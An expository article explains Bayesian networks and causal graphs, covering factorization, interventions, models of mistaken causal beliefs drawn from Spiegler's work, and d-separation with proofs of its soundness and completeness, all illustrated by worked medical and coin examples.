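# Bayesian networks as models of causal belief, and when two causal graphs are observationally equivalent

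## Causal graphs and what they claim

A causal graph is a diagram in which points represent variables and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Adding a probability for each variable that depends on its direct causes turns the graph into a Bayesian network, which can be used to calculate how likely any combination of events is. Statisticians use these networks to draw causal conclusions from data. Psychologists and economists also use them to describe a person's beliefs about causes, whether or not those beliefs are correct. Different graphs can fit the same data equally well, which is a difficulty for both uses.

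Suppose a doctor notices that patients with Alzheimer's disease often have amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The plaques may cause the disease, the disease may cause the plaques, or a third condition may cause both. In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen (2021) base an example on this problem, using 80 simulated patients and a second brain abnormality, neurofibrillary tangles.

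| Patients with | Healthy | Diseased | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither plaque nor tangles | 18 | 12 | 0.6 |
| plaque only | 7 | 3 | 0.7 |
| tangles only | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| plaque and tangles | 9 | 21 | 0.3 |

Overall, 16 of the 40 patients with plaque are healthy, compared with 20 of the 40 without it, so plaque looks harmful. But among patients without tangles, those with plaque are healthy more often, and the same is true among patients with tangles. From the same counts, a doctor who thinks plaque leads to tangles and illness will expect a plaque-clearing drug to help, while one who thinks tangles lead to both plaque and illness will expect it to do harm. The same problem affects everyday decisions. Long hospital stays are associated with a higher risk of death, and a patient who blames infections caught on the ward will be slower to seek treatment than one who blames the severity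 of the illness.

### Probabilities and arrows

A joint probability is the probability that several things are all true. In the table, the joint probability of plaque, tangles and good health is 9/80, or about 0.11. The joint distribution p gives the joint probability of every combination of values. When these probabilities are the true long-run frequencies, p is the objective distribution.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing among the cases where another holds:

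p(healthy | plaque) = p(healthy, plaque) / p(plaque) = (16/80) / (40/80) = 0.4

Two variables x and y are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, so p(x | y) = p(x). They are conditionally independent given a third variable z if this is true once z is known, so p(x | y, z) = p(x | z). In that case, philosophers say that z "screens off" x from y.

The graphs are directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs. They are directed because every link is an arrow, and acyclic because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The terms for relations between variables come from genealogy. In the graph drug → plaque → health ← tangles, the parents of health are its direct causes, plaque and tangles. Its ancestors are all its causes, direct and indirect, so they also include the drug. The descendants of the drug are plaque and health, the variables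 it causes directly or indirectly.

"Direct" always means direct relative to the variables in the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. Adding the loss of nerve cells as a step between plaque and health may turn plaque from a parent of health into a more distant ancestor. An arrow also does not specify the sign or size of the effect, as Spiegler (2019) makes explicit in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*. Two doctors can share a graph even if one thinks plaque is deadly and the other thinks it is protective.

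### Chain, fork and collider

Three variables with two arrows between them can form three basic patterns.

In a chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. The knob on a gas grill sets the flame, and the flame cooks the meat (knob → flame → meat). The knob's position helps predict how the meat will cook, but it doesn't improve the prediction once someone has seen the flame.

In a fork, one variable affects two others. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a survey of the field by Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), uses the example fitness ← jogging → weight loss. Fitness and weight loss are correlated in the population because joggers tend to have both. The graph implies that this correlation disappears among people who jog the same amount.

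In a collider, two variables affect a third, the reverse of a fork. Suppose a university admits applicants who are able and applicants whose wealthy parents make donations, so that ability → admission ← parental wealth. Half of all applicants are able and half have wealthy parents, the two are independent, and either is enough for admission. Among admitted students, two thirds are able, but among admitted students with wealthy parents, only half are. Parental wealth is unrelated to ability among applicants but becomes informative about it among admitted students, because those with wealthy parents did not need ability to get in. Psychologists call this explaining away. It depends on the two causes being substitutes. If they work mainly in combination, evidence of one can make the other more likely.

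So knowing the middle variable removes the correlation between the other two in the chain and the fork, and typically creates one in the collider. The d-separation rule extends this to paths of any length in larger graphs.

### The Markov condition and the factorization formula

All three patterns rest on the causal Markov condition, the assumption that every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Once the direct causes are known, knowing what produced them doesn't help predict the variable. In the chain, the flame is the meat's only parent, so the meat is independent of the knob once the flame is known. In the collider, ability has no parents and wealth is not its descendant, so the two are independent. Admission is a descendant of ability, so the condition does not imply that ability and wealth remain independent once admission is known.

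The condition can fail when the graph leaves something out. Ambuehl and colleagues note that jogging is not the only exercise that makes people fit and thin. Cycling does too, so fitness and weight loss will stay correlated even among people who jog equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other failures. Controlling for a common cause may not remove the whole correlation between its effects if researchers record the cause only as "high" or "low", and two variables that overlap by definition will be correlated though neither causes the other. Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, doubt that the condition must hold when causes are truly indeterministic. Its defenders reply that randomized trials already rely on a special case of it: if a coin flip decides who takes a drug and recovery is still correlated with taking it, researchers conclude that the drug works. The dispute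 matters less when a graph represents someone's beliefs, because the condition then describes what the person is committed to, whether or not it is true.

With the condition in hand, a graph yields a formula for the whole joint distribution. The starting point is the chain rule of probability, which comes from applying the definition of conditional probability again and again and is true of any variables in any order:

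p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Now put causes before their effects, which is always possible in a graph without loops. Behind the bar in each term stand all the earlier variables. They include every parent of the variable in front of the bar and none of its descendants. By the Markov condition, the earlier variables that are not parents make no difference, so they can go. What remains is the factorization formula:

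p(x₁, …, xₙ) = the product, over all variables, of p(variable | its parents)

For the grill, the chain rule gives p(knob) · p(flame | knob) · p(meat | knob, flame), and the last term simplifies to p(meat | flame). This simplification depends on the order of the variables. The order knob, meat, flame gives p(knob) · p(meat | knob) · p(flame | knob, meat), which is equally correct, but none of its terms simplify.

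A full joint distribution over ten yes-or-no variables takes 1,023 separate numbers, but the formula needs at most 80 if no variable has more than three parents. Spiegler sees this as a reason people might think in causal graphs, since nobody can take in a distribution over many variables as a whole, but a person can learn a few correlations and combine them into a story.

### Seeing and doing

A causal graph implies which variables are independent given which others, and what would happen if someone intervened on a variable. The factorization formula expresses only the independences. With two variables, p(x) · p(y | x) and p(y) · p(x | y) both equal p(x, y), so X → Y and Y → X fit the same observations but imply different effects of an intervention. Graphs that match in this way are observationally equivalent. A tutorial on the forum LessWrong, *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, separates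 statistical DAGs, which model only the joint distribution, from causal DAGs, which also model the process that generates the data. *Causal Inference* (2025) stresses that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those that suffice for associations.

An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In the graph, the arrows into that variable disappear. In the formula, its own factor disappears and all the others stay as they were:

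p(all other variables | do(x)) = the product, over all variables except X, of p(variable | its parents), with X fixed at x

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave this rule with the notation "set" instead of "do" and drew two consequences from it. First, an intervention can change only the descendants of the variable it sets. Second, if the data include all the parents of that variable, an investigator with the right graph can calculate the effect of an intervention that nobody has carried out.

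The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with numbers. Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency, which she cannot detect. It makes her eat bananas and it also gives her migraines: banana ← deficiency → migraine. The deficiency is present on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. The factorization is

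p(deficiency) · p(banana | deficiency) · p(migraine | deficiency)

Someone who only observes Cheryl will find a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and on about 12% of the days when she does not. To find the probability of a migraine when she is made to eat one, we delete the middle factor and sum over the two states of the deficiency: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The probability is also 0.26 when she is made to abstain. Eating a banana is evidence of the deficiency when we only observe her, but not when we intervene. If Cheryl relied on the observed frequencies, she would give up bananas without reducing her migraines.

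A randomized trial is a real intervention of this kind, because random assignment replaces the usual reasons for taking a drug. Ambuehl and colleagues give the military draft lottery as another example, since it separates service from the social background that otherwise helps determine who serves.

### What a missing arrow rules out

A missing arrow in a causal graph is a stronger assumption than an arrow. As Brito explains in a chapter on linear causal models, an arrow means only that a direct effect may exist. If X and Y are independent, the graph X → Y still fits the data, with an effect of zero, but the graph with no arrow between them does not fit if the two are correlated.

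Pearl illustrates the point with a farming problem in which fumigants affect oat yields partly by killing eelworms in the soil. His diagram has no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the yield. The missing arrow represents the biological claim that these worms harm the crop only through conditions after treatment. By the usual convention, a DAG also shows every common cause of its variables, so having no arrow between two variables means that they have no hidden common cause and that neither directly affects the other.

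A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any joint distribution. It can still be wrong about interventions, because an arrow from plaque to disease excludes an effect of disease on plaque. Many researchers add the minimality condition, which forbids any arrow that could be deleted without contradicting the data. An arrow then means that a dependence exists, rather than only that one may exist.

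Variables often affect each other, as income and consumption do, but the ban on loops prevents a graph from showing this directly. The standard solution is to give each variable a date. Income in one period affects consumption in the next, which affects later income, and no arrow points back in time. The resulting model has many more variables. Economists who want a static model can instead replace the loop with its reduced form, which expresses its variables directly in terms of outside causes.

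### From expert systems to mistaken beliefs

The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of drawing causes as arrows in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed most of the modern theory in the 1980s. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, sought a computational model of human inference. Artificial intelligence then relied on expert systems built from fixed rules, which Pearl considered brittle, and according to *Communications of the ACM*, researchers who preferred probabilities were outside the mainstream. Psychologists took up the graphs around 2000 to study how people, including young children, learn and reason about causes, and economists took them up later. Spiegler (2014), in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, started from the chain rule and asked what people would believe if they left out conditioning variables that matter. In the journal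 version, Spiegler (2016) modeled a decision maker who fits a subjective causal graph to long-run data and may end up with distorted beliefs. Ellis and Thysen credit that article as the first to model mistaken causal reasoning with DAGs.

In one of the 2014 examples, a chemical in a patient's blood rises when the patient takes a certain medicine and also when the patient's health improves, so the true graph is medicine → chemical ← health. The patient's subjective graph is medicine → chemical → health. The medicine does nothing for the disease and has unpleasant side effects. If these are mild enough, the patient may keep taking it for fear that a fall in the chemical would make the disease worse.

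## How a person with a fixed graph turns data into beliefs

The factorization formula gives the right joint distribution when the independences that a graph implies really hold. A person with a mistaken graph can still apply it. For each variable, they find out how often it takes each value given its parents in their graph, and then they multiply these frequencies together. If R is the person's subjective graph and p is the objective distribution, this produces the subjective belief p_R:

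p_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = the product, over all variables, of p(variable | its parents in R)

Each factor on the right is a true frequency, so the person makes no measurement errors. Any error in their beliefs comes from independences that R implies but p does not satisfy.

### Sixteen observations

Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate the procedure with 16 observations of three yes-or-no variables. The data come from the graph X → Y ← Z, so X and Z have no effect on each other. The variables have no meaning in the survey, but they fit Spiegler's medicine example if X is taking the medicine, Y is a high level of the chemical and Z is good health.

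| Medicine (X) | Good health (Z) | Observations | With high chemical (Y = 1) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| yes | no | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| yes | yes | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

A patient who believes the true graph needs p(X), p(Z) and p(Y | X, Z). The first two are one half each, and the last column of the table gives the third. The chemical is usually high if the patient takes the medicine or is healthy, and usually low otherwise. The patient learns this pattern from the data, because a graph does not specify how causes combine. With other data, the patient might have found that the chemical rises only when both causes are present.

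Now take a patient who believes the chain X → Y → Z, in which the chemical affects health. This patient needs p(X), p(Y | X) and p(Z | Y). The chemical is high in 6 of the 8 cases with medicine and 4 of the 8 without it, or 0.75 and 0.50. Health is good in 6 of the 10 cases with a high chemical level and 2 of the 6 with a low one, or 0.60 and 0.33. Putting these together gives

p_R(healthy | medicine) = 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.33 ≈ 0.53

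p_R(healthy | no medicine) = 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.33 ≈ 0.47

In the data, exactly half of each group is healthy. The patient never compared medicine with health directly. Instead, they combined the medicine's real effect on the chemical with a real correlation between the chemical and health, which together suggest a benefit that does not exist.

### From the empty graph to the complete one

The same 16 observations give different beliefs under different graphs.

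| Graph | Numbers to measure | Chance that X, Y and Z are all 1 | Chance of Z with X | Chance of Z without X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no arrows | 3 | 0.156 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X → Y → Z | 5 | 0.225 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| X → Y ← Z | 6 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| all pairs linked | 7 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A complete graph has an arrow between every pair of variables. Each variable then has all the earlier ones as parents, so the factorization formula is the chain rule of probability, and p_R equals p for any p.

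At the other extreme, a person with an empty graph thinks that nothing is related to anything else. They measure only the marginals, the frequencies of each variable on its own, and multiply them. In the example, they correctly believe that medicine and health are unrelated, but they miss the effects of both on the chemical.

Spiegler points out that adding arrows to the true graph never distorts the person's belief p_R, because the effect along an extra arrow can be zero. Beliefs can be distorted only if an arrow is missing or misplaced, and even then some may stay correct.

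### Why the observed proportions are the best fit

Statisticians usually fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For a causal graph whose variables each have a few possible values, these are exactly the proportions the patient used.

Six of the eight cases with medicine have a high chemical level. If θ is the probability of a high level given the medicine, the probability of these eight results is θ⁶(1 − θ)². This probability is largest when 6/θ = 2/(1 − θ), so θ = 6/8, the observed proportion. The probability of the whole dataset is a product of factors like this one. Each unknown probability appears in only one factor, so maximizing each factor separately maximizes the whole product.

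So the patient whose graph is a chain has done the statistics properly. The fit is the best that graph allows, though another graph might fit better.

A person may also start with opinions about how strong the effects are. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a common way to model these opinions by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. Adding one imaginary case of a high chemical level and one of a low level lowers the estimate for patients on the medicine from 6/8 to 7/10. As real data accumulate, the imaginary cases stop mattering. Most of the economic theory skips this stage and assumes that the person knows the relevant long-run frequencies exactly.

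### Beliefs that change with the facts

Economists have traditionally modeled disagreement by giving people different priors, which are fixed beliefs that do not depend on the objective distribution p. Spiegler contrasts this with a person whose graph is fixed but whose belief p_R changes whenever p changes in a way that affects the measured frequencies.

Suppose that half of all patients take the medicine and half are healthy, as before, but the chemical is now high exactly when a patient takes the medicine, is healthy, or both. The patient whose graph is the chain will conclude that the medicine raises the chance of good health from 0.33 to 0.67. If the chemical instead stopped responding to health, the patient would see that it no longer predicts health and correctly conclude that the medicine does nothing. A person with a fixed prior about the medicine would believe the same thing in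 all these cases.

A person's graph and the objective distribution p together determine their belief, so an economist who has specified both cannot also choose the belief. This makes the theory more disciplined than one that allows any prior. People with different graphs will disagree, but the economist can calculate how. When all the variables are in fact independent, they will all agree and be right. A person's own behavior can also change p, and so change what they believe.

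### What the graph might represent

The general idea in *Behavioral Implications of Causal Misperceptions* (Spiegler 2020) is that people impose causal interpretations on the correlations they observe. There are several ways to understand this, all with the same formula for p_R.

The graph may be an ordinary person's intuitive story about how things work. The story determines which correlations the person pays attention to, and the person then interprets them causally.

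The graph may also represent a professional forecaster's formal model. The model has one equation for each variable, ordered so that no variable helps explain an earlier one. The forecaster adjusts the shape of each equation until it fits perfectly but never changes which variables appear in it. Spiegler doubts that successful forecasting should work this way but thinks that some forecasters do something similar. One forecasting company reported that most of its clients wanted stories rather than results for hundreds of variables that they would have to sort through.

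A person might behave as if they had a graph without holding any explicit causal theory. Spiegler imagines someone with access to a huge database who asks it one question per variable and multiplies the answers. To evaluate an action, for example, they might ask what it usually leads to and then how good those consequences usually are, which corresponds to the chain action → consequence → payoff. This is a natural way to think, but it ignores anything that affects both the consequence and the payoff. On this reading, the person's mistake is asking "the wrong questions".

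A person with the right graph can still form mistaken beliefs, so a mistaken belief alone does not show that the person's graph is wrong. Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, model a person who starts with the true graph and the true distribution but does not work out everything that new information implies. In one of their examples, two bidders compete for an object whose value is the sum of their private signals. Winning with a low bid suggests that the other bidder had a bad signal. A bidder who cannot reason from the hypothetical event of winning misses this and bids too much, which economists call the winner's curse. When the true graph has only one path between any two variables, as in this example, the person's beliefs are the same as those of someone who fits a single, possibly wrong, graph to the data. In more complicated graphs, the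 beliefs may not match any single graph.

### Filling in missing data

In Spiegler's third account, the graph describes the limits of the available data. Suppose some medical records list the medicine and the chemical, while others list the chemical and the patient's health. No record lists all three, and chance determines which variable is missing. An analyst wants a complete spreadsheet.

The analyst can fill each gap using the variable that the two kinds of record share. If a record shows a high chemical level but not the patient's health, the analyst looks at the records that do include health, finds that 60% of patients with a high level are healthy, and fills in "healthy" with probability 0.6. They fill in missing information about the medicine in the same way. The two parts of the completed spreadsheet then have these distributions:

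p(medicine, chemical) · p(health | chemical)

p(chemical, health) · p(medicine | chemical)

By the definition of conditional probability, both are equal to

p(medicine) · p(chemical | medicine) · p(health | chemical)

This is the formula for the chain medicine → chemical → health. With the frequencies from the 16 observations, 53% of the patients who take the medicine will be healthy in the completed spreadsheet, compared with 47% of the others. The analyst reaches the same false belief as the patient who believes in the chain, without starting from a causal theory. Many joint distributions, including the true one, are compatible with the two kinds of record. The procedure selects the one in which medicine and health are independent given the chemical.

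*Data Monkeys* (Spiegler, 2017) develops this account for an analyst who combines several datasets with partly overlapping variables and fills in the missing entries. The people who use the completed spreadsheet do not distinguish the real entries from the filled-in ones, so the spreadsheet becomes their working belief.

With more than two datasets, the order in which the analyst combines them matters. In the 2014 version, the analyst starts with one dataset and at each step adds the one that shares the most variables with those already included. Suppose a third dataset covers health and employment. An analyst who starts with the dataset on medicine and the chemical would then add the one on the chemical and health, and finally the one on health and employment, which gives the chain medicine → chemical → health → employment. If the analyst added health and employment second, that dataset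 would share no variables with the first, and the analyst would treat the two pairs as independent.

At each step, the analyst fills the gaps in both directions and gives up if the two results disagree. Spiegler proves that the results always agree, whatever the objective distribution, if and only if the datasets have the running intersection property. This means the datasets can be ordered so that, for each one after the first, all the variables it shares with earlier datasets appear together in a single one of them. The three datasets above have this property because the employment data share only health with the earlier datasets, and health appears in the second.

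If records of medicine and health replace the employment data, the property fails, because the new records share medicine with the first dataset and health with the second, but neither of those contains both. The analyst has already constructed a relationship between medicine and health, and the new records will usually contradict it. An analyst who stopped after two datasets would still end up with a chain, but which chain would depend on the dataset they started with.

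When the property holds, the final belief always corresponds to a perfect graph, in which any two direct causes of the same variable have an arrow between them. This procedure for handling missing data therefore cannot explain why someone believes X → Y ← Z with no link between X and Z. The procedure also produces only a joint distribution, so it does not explain why the analyst would think that the chemical affects health and not the reverse.

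### Why the person does not notice

Spiegler raises the most obvious objection to this theory. A person with enough data to measure the frequencies in the formula might also have enough to test their graph and reject it as wrong.

The fitted chain is easy to test in the medicine example. It implies that 53% of patients on the medicine and 47% of the others are healthy, but a count shows 50% in both groups. The chain also implies that medicine and health are independent given the chemical, but among patients with a high chemical level, three of the six who take the medicine are healthy, compared with three of the four who do not.

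One reply is that people who are confident in a graph do not look for evidence against it. The patient has measured how the medicine affects the chemical and how the chemical relates to health. If the chain were right, comparing medicine and health directly would add nothing, so the patient has no reason to do it. Ambuehl and colleagues acknowledge that such models assume a person who follows their graph "dogmatically". That is a strong assumption when the stakes are high and the comparison is easy to make. In experiments, some people do check a proposed graph against the data, while others make no consistent use of the data.

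On the missing-data account, by contrast, the person cannot make the comparison because no record contains both medicine and health, so nothing in the data contradicts the chain. This explanation does not require the person to be stubborn, but it works only for perfect graphs and only until someone collects the missing records.

A misfit can also be hard to detect in a small sample. The fitted true graph makes the 16 observations only about 1.7 times as probable as the fitted chain does, which gives a person little reason to abandon a story that seems plausible. With 1,600 observations in the same proportions, the ratio would be about 10²². Small samples therefore help to explain mistakes in everyday life, but they can't justify a model that assumes the person knows the long-run frequencies.

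In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) model an agent who does change their mind. The agent assigns probabilities to several causal models and turns to new ones after seeing something that all the current ones rule out. In one example, a governor in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the governor learned that the policy had been a mistake. But the paper also describes an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual every morning to make the sun rise. Because the tribe has never skipped a day, it has seen nothing that contradicts its beliefs.

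In this model, the agent rethinks only after seeing something that had a probability of zero. No single patient in the medicine example could prompt this, because the fitted chain gives every combination of medicine, chemical and health a positive probability.

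## Reading independence off a graph: d-separation

A subjective belief p_R can be wrong only if the graph R implies an independence that the objective distribution p violates. The causal Markov condition gives the independences that hold once a variable's parents are known, and together these imply many others. The d-separation rule ("d" for "directional") finds all of them by checking paths in the graph.

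A path is a series of links between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable inside a path is a collider on that path if the arrows on both sides point into it. Let Z be the set of variables whose values someone knows. Z blocks a path if the path contains either

- a non-collider that is in Z, or
- a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, and two sets of variables if it blocks every path from a member of one set to a member of the other. A path that Z does not block is called open.

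### Why colliders work the other way round

Two variables x and y are independent given z exactly when their joint probability splits into two factors, one that does not contain y and one that does not contain x. The factorization formula shows when this happens:

- Chain, x → z → y: p(x) · p(z | x) · p(y | z)
- Fork, x ← z → y: p(z) · p(x | z) · p(y | z)
- Collider, x → z ← y: p(x) · p(y) · p(z | x, y)

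In the chain and the fork, no term contains both x and y. For a fixed z, the product therefore splits into a factor with x and a factor with y, so x and y are independent given z. In the collider, the last term contains both. If z is unknown, summing over its values turns that term into 1 and leaves p(x) · p(y), so x and y are independent. But if z is known, the term remains and usually makes x and y dependent.

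Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings if at least one of them shows heads. There are four equally likely outcomes. If the bell rings, the coins can't both show tails, so the probability that the first coin shows heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we then learn that the second coin shows heads, two outcomes remain and the probability falls back to 1/2. If the second coin shows tails, the first must show heads.

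When the bell is silent, both coins must show tails, so neither coin gives further information about the other. The coins are still dependent given the bell, because conditional independence has to hold for every value of the known variable, and it fails when the bell rings.

This is the university admissions example with coins in place of ability and parental wealth. Statisticians call this kind of correlation Berkson's paradox when it comes from selecting a sample. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study that includes only students with low exam grades. Procrastination and test anxiety may be correlated in that sample even if they are unrelated among students in general.

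Ambuehl and colleagues explain the Monty Hall problem this way too. A car is hidden behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host then opens another that he knows hides a goat. The contestant's choice and the car's location are independent, but both affect which door the host opens. Once he has opened it, the choice and the location are no longer independent, and switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three.

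A known collider does not always make its causes compete. For two independent causes, Ambuehl and colleagues give a condition under which one explains away the other. It compares how likely the effect is with and without the first cause:

p(effect | first cause present, second cause) / p(effect | first cause absent, second cause)

Explaining away occurs if this ratio is lower when the second cause is present than when it is absent. In the bell example, the ratio is 1 if the second coin shows heads, since the bell rings anyway, and infinite if it shows tails. Suppose instead that the bell rings with probability 0.9 if both coins show heads and 0.1 otherwise. The ratio is then 9 if the second coin shows heads and 1 if it shows tails. Hearing the bell raises the probability of heads on the first coin to 0.83, and learning that the second coin shows heads raises it further, to 0.90.

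The rule also covers the collider's descendants, because they carry information about the collider. Suppose a friend reports whether the original bell rang and is right 90% of the time. If the friend says that it rang, the probability that the first coin shows heads is 0.64. Learning that the second coin shows heads lowers it to 0.50. The coins are therefore dependent given the report, even though the report leaves some doubt about whether the bell rang. Similarly, a researcher who studies only a university's graduates will find a correlation between ability and parental wealth, because graduation is a descendant of admission.

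### A graph with six variables

Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a workshop paper from 1988 that later went online, use an example in which either rain or a broken pipe can wet the pavement and make someone slip. Suppose that the season affects both the rain and the chance of a broken pipe, and that a broken pipe also lowers the water pressure. The graph then has six arrows:

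- season → rain
- season → pipe
- rain → pavement
- pipe → pavement
- pavement → slip
- pipe → pressure

Two paths connect rain and the pipe. One is the fork rain ← season → pipe, and the other is the collider rain → pavement ← pipe.

| Variables | Known (Z) | d-separated? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain and pipe | nothing | no | The path through the season is open. |
| rain and pipe | season | yes | The season blocks one path, and the unknown collider (pavement) blocks the other. |
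| rain and pipe | season, slip | no | The slip is a descendant of the pavement, so it opens the second path. |
| rain and pressure | season, slip | no | The open path continues from the pipe to the pressure. |
| rain and pressure | season, slip, pipe | yes | The pipe is a non-collider on both paths and blocks them. |
| season and slip | rain | no | The path season → pipe → pavement → slip is open. |
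| season and slip | pavement | yes | Every path to the slip passes through the pavement, which is a non-collider there. |

In the first three rows, rain and the pipe are dependent, then independent, then dependent again as more becomes known. If the season is known and someone slips, learning that the pipe is intact makes rain more likely. Controlling for more variables is therefore not always safer.

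The pavement is a collider on the path between rain and the pipe but a non-collider on the path from rain to the slip, so conditioning on it opens the first path and blocks the second.

No set Z can d-separate two variables that have an arrow between them, because that arrow is a path with no variable in the middle to block it. If two variables have no arrow between them, the parents of whichever comes later in the causal order always d-separate them. For example, the pavement d-separates the season from the slip.

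### A procedure for larger graphs

Checking every path soon becomes impractical as a graph grows. Suppose one variable affects two others, which both affect a fourth, and 20 of these diamonds are joined in a chain, each starting at the variable where the last one ended. The graph has 61 variables and 80 arrows, but more than a million paths lead from the first variable to the last.

Lauritzen, Dawid and colleagues, in *Independence properties of directed markov fields*, introduced an equivalent test that avoids listing paths. Lauritzen (2010), in *Markov properties for directed graphs*, sets it out step by step. To find out whether Z d-separates x and y:

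1. Keep only x, y, the variables in Z and all their ancestors.
2. Link any two variables that share a child in the remaining graph.
3. Drop all the arrowheads.
4. Delete the variables in Z, along with their links.

Z d-separates x and y if no path now connects them. Statisticians call the result of the first three steps a moral graph, because the second step "marries" the parents.

Rain and water pressure are d-separated when only the season is known. To check this, we first remove the pavement and the slip, because neither is an ancestor of rain, pressure or the season. No two of the remaining variables share a child, so we add no edges, and dropping the arrowheads leaves rain – season – pipe – pressure. Deleting the season then disconnects rain from pressure.

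If the slip is also known, the pavement stays in the graph because it is an ancestor of the slip. Rain and the pipe are both parents of the pavement, so they get a link. Deleting the season and the slip now leaves the path rain – pipe – pressure, so rain and pressure are not d-separated.

Sometimes a collider stays in the graph only because it is an ancestor of x or y, and not of anything in Z. The link between its parents is then harmless, because nothing below the collider is in Z and so a path from the collider down to x or y is already open.

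Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013) give a faster method in *d-Separation*, a paper from 1989. It searches outward from x and moves from one link to the next only if Z does not block the path at the variable between them. They prove that a path that crosses itself never needs checking, because whenever such a path is open, a simpler path is also open. The running time is proportional to the number of arrows. The moral graph can take longer because linking parents may add many links, although the difference disappears if every variable has few parents. In one run, the search also finds every variable that Z d-separates from x, whereas the moral graph has to be rebuilt for each candidate.

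### Soundness and completeness

A distribution is consistent with a graph if the graph's factorization formula reproduces it exactly. D-separation is provably sound, meaning that if Z d-separates x and y, then x and y are independent given Z in every distribution consistent with the graph. It is also provably complete, meaning that if Z does not d-separate x and y, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution.

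The moral graph leads to a short proof of soundness, which appears in the University of Oxford's *Chapter 6 Directed Graphical Models*. In the six-variable example, the factorization formula is

p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(pipe | season) · p(pavement | rain, pipe) · p(slip | pavement) · p(pressure | pipe)

If only the season is known, summing over the slip and then over the pavement turns their terms into 1. The rest can be grouped as

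[p(season) · p(rain | season)] · [p(pipe | season) · p(pressure | pipe)]

The first bracket contains neither the pipe nor the pressure, and the second does not contain rain, so rain is independent of the pressure given the season.

The same reasoning works for any graph. Each term contains one variable and its parents, and the moral graph links them all to each other. If deleting Z leaves x and y disconnected, no term can contain variables from both sides, so the product splits. If the slip is known, summing over the pavement still leaves a term that contains both rain and the pipe, which the moral graph represents with a link between these two parents.

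Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, also from the 1988 workshop, prove soundness without using the formula. They start from four rules that conditional independence always obeys, whatever else is known:

- Symmetry: if x is independent of y, then y is independent of x.
- Decomposition: if x is independent of y and w together, it is independent of y alone.
- Weak union: if x is independent of y and w together, it is independent of w given y.
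- Contraction: if x is independent of y, and independent of w given y, it is independent of y and w together.

The proof adds variables to the graph one at a time in causal order. Each new variable is independent of the other earlier ones given its parents, and the four rules extend this to every new d-separation. The proof uses no other properties of probability, so it also covers other relations that obey the rules, such as zero partial correlation.

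To prove that d-separation is complete, Geiger and Pearl construct a distribution in which x and y are dependent given Z. They take the open path between x and y with the fewest colliders and delete every arrow that is neither on this path nor on a route from one of its colliders down to Z. At most one path now connects any two variables, so effects along different paths cannot cancel out. They then choose a normal distribution in which neighboring variables are correlated, and show that x and y are dependent given Z. Deleting an arrow is equivalent to setting its effect to zero, so this distribution is also consistent with the original graph.

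Geiger and Pearl can also combine these examples into a single distribution. Each variable becomes a list with one entry from each example, and the examples are independent of one another. An independence holds in the combined distribution only if it holds in every example, so the only independences left are those d-separation finds. Meek (2013, first published in 1995) proved in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* that every graph also has such a distribution when its variables can take only a few values, such as yes and no. These distributions are called "faithful" to the graph, a property that matters when researchers try to learn a graph from data.

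Variables can be independent even when they are not d-separated, and this is consistent with completeness. Suppose that a bell rings exactly when two coins show different sides. The first coin has an arrow into the bell, so no set of variables d-separates them. But if the second coin is fair, the bell rings half the time whichever side the first coin shows, so the first coin and the bell are independent. If the second coin shows heads 60% of the time, they are dependent, because the bell rings 40% of the time when the first coin shows heads and 60% of the time when it shows tails. The graph is the same in both cases, so the independence cannot be read off the graph alone.

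Researchers have recently used proof-checking software to verify parts of the theory. *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (Sargsyan, 2026) verifies an interventional form of soundness on all finite graphs. Its proof for conditioning on observations covers only the chain, fork and collider. Zhang and colleagues proved that d-separation matches a condition on how values pass through a graph when each variable is a function of its parents and an unobserved error term. The condition does not involve probabilities, so it helps to explain why a rule about paths works.

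### What a person with a given graph must believe

The objective distribution p may or may not be consistent with a person's graph R, but the fitted belief p_R always is, because it is a product of the form that R requires. Soundness therefore applies to p_R, so the person must believe every independence that corresponds to a d-separation in R, even if the data contradict it. This assumes that the person works out everything their fitted graph implies, which real people do not always do.

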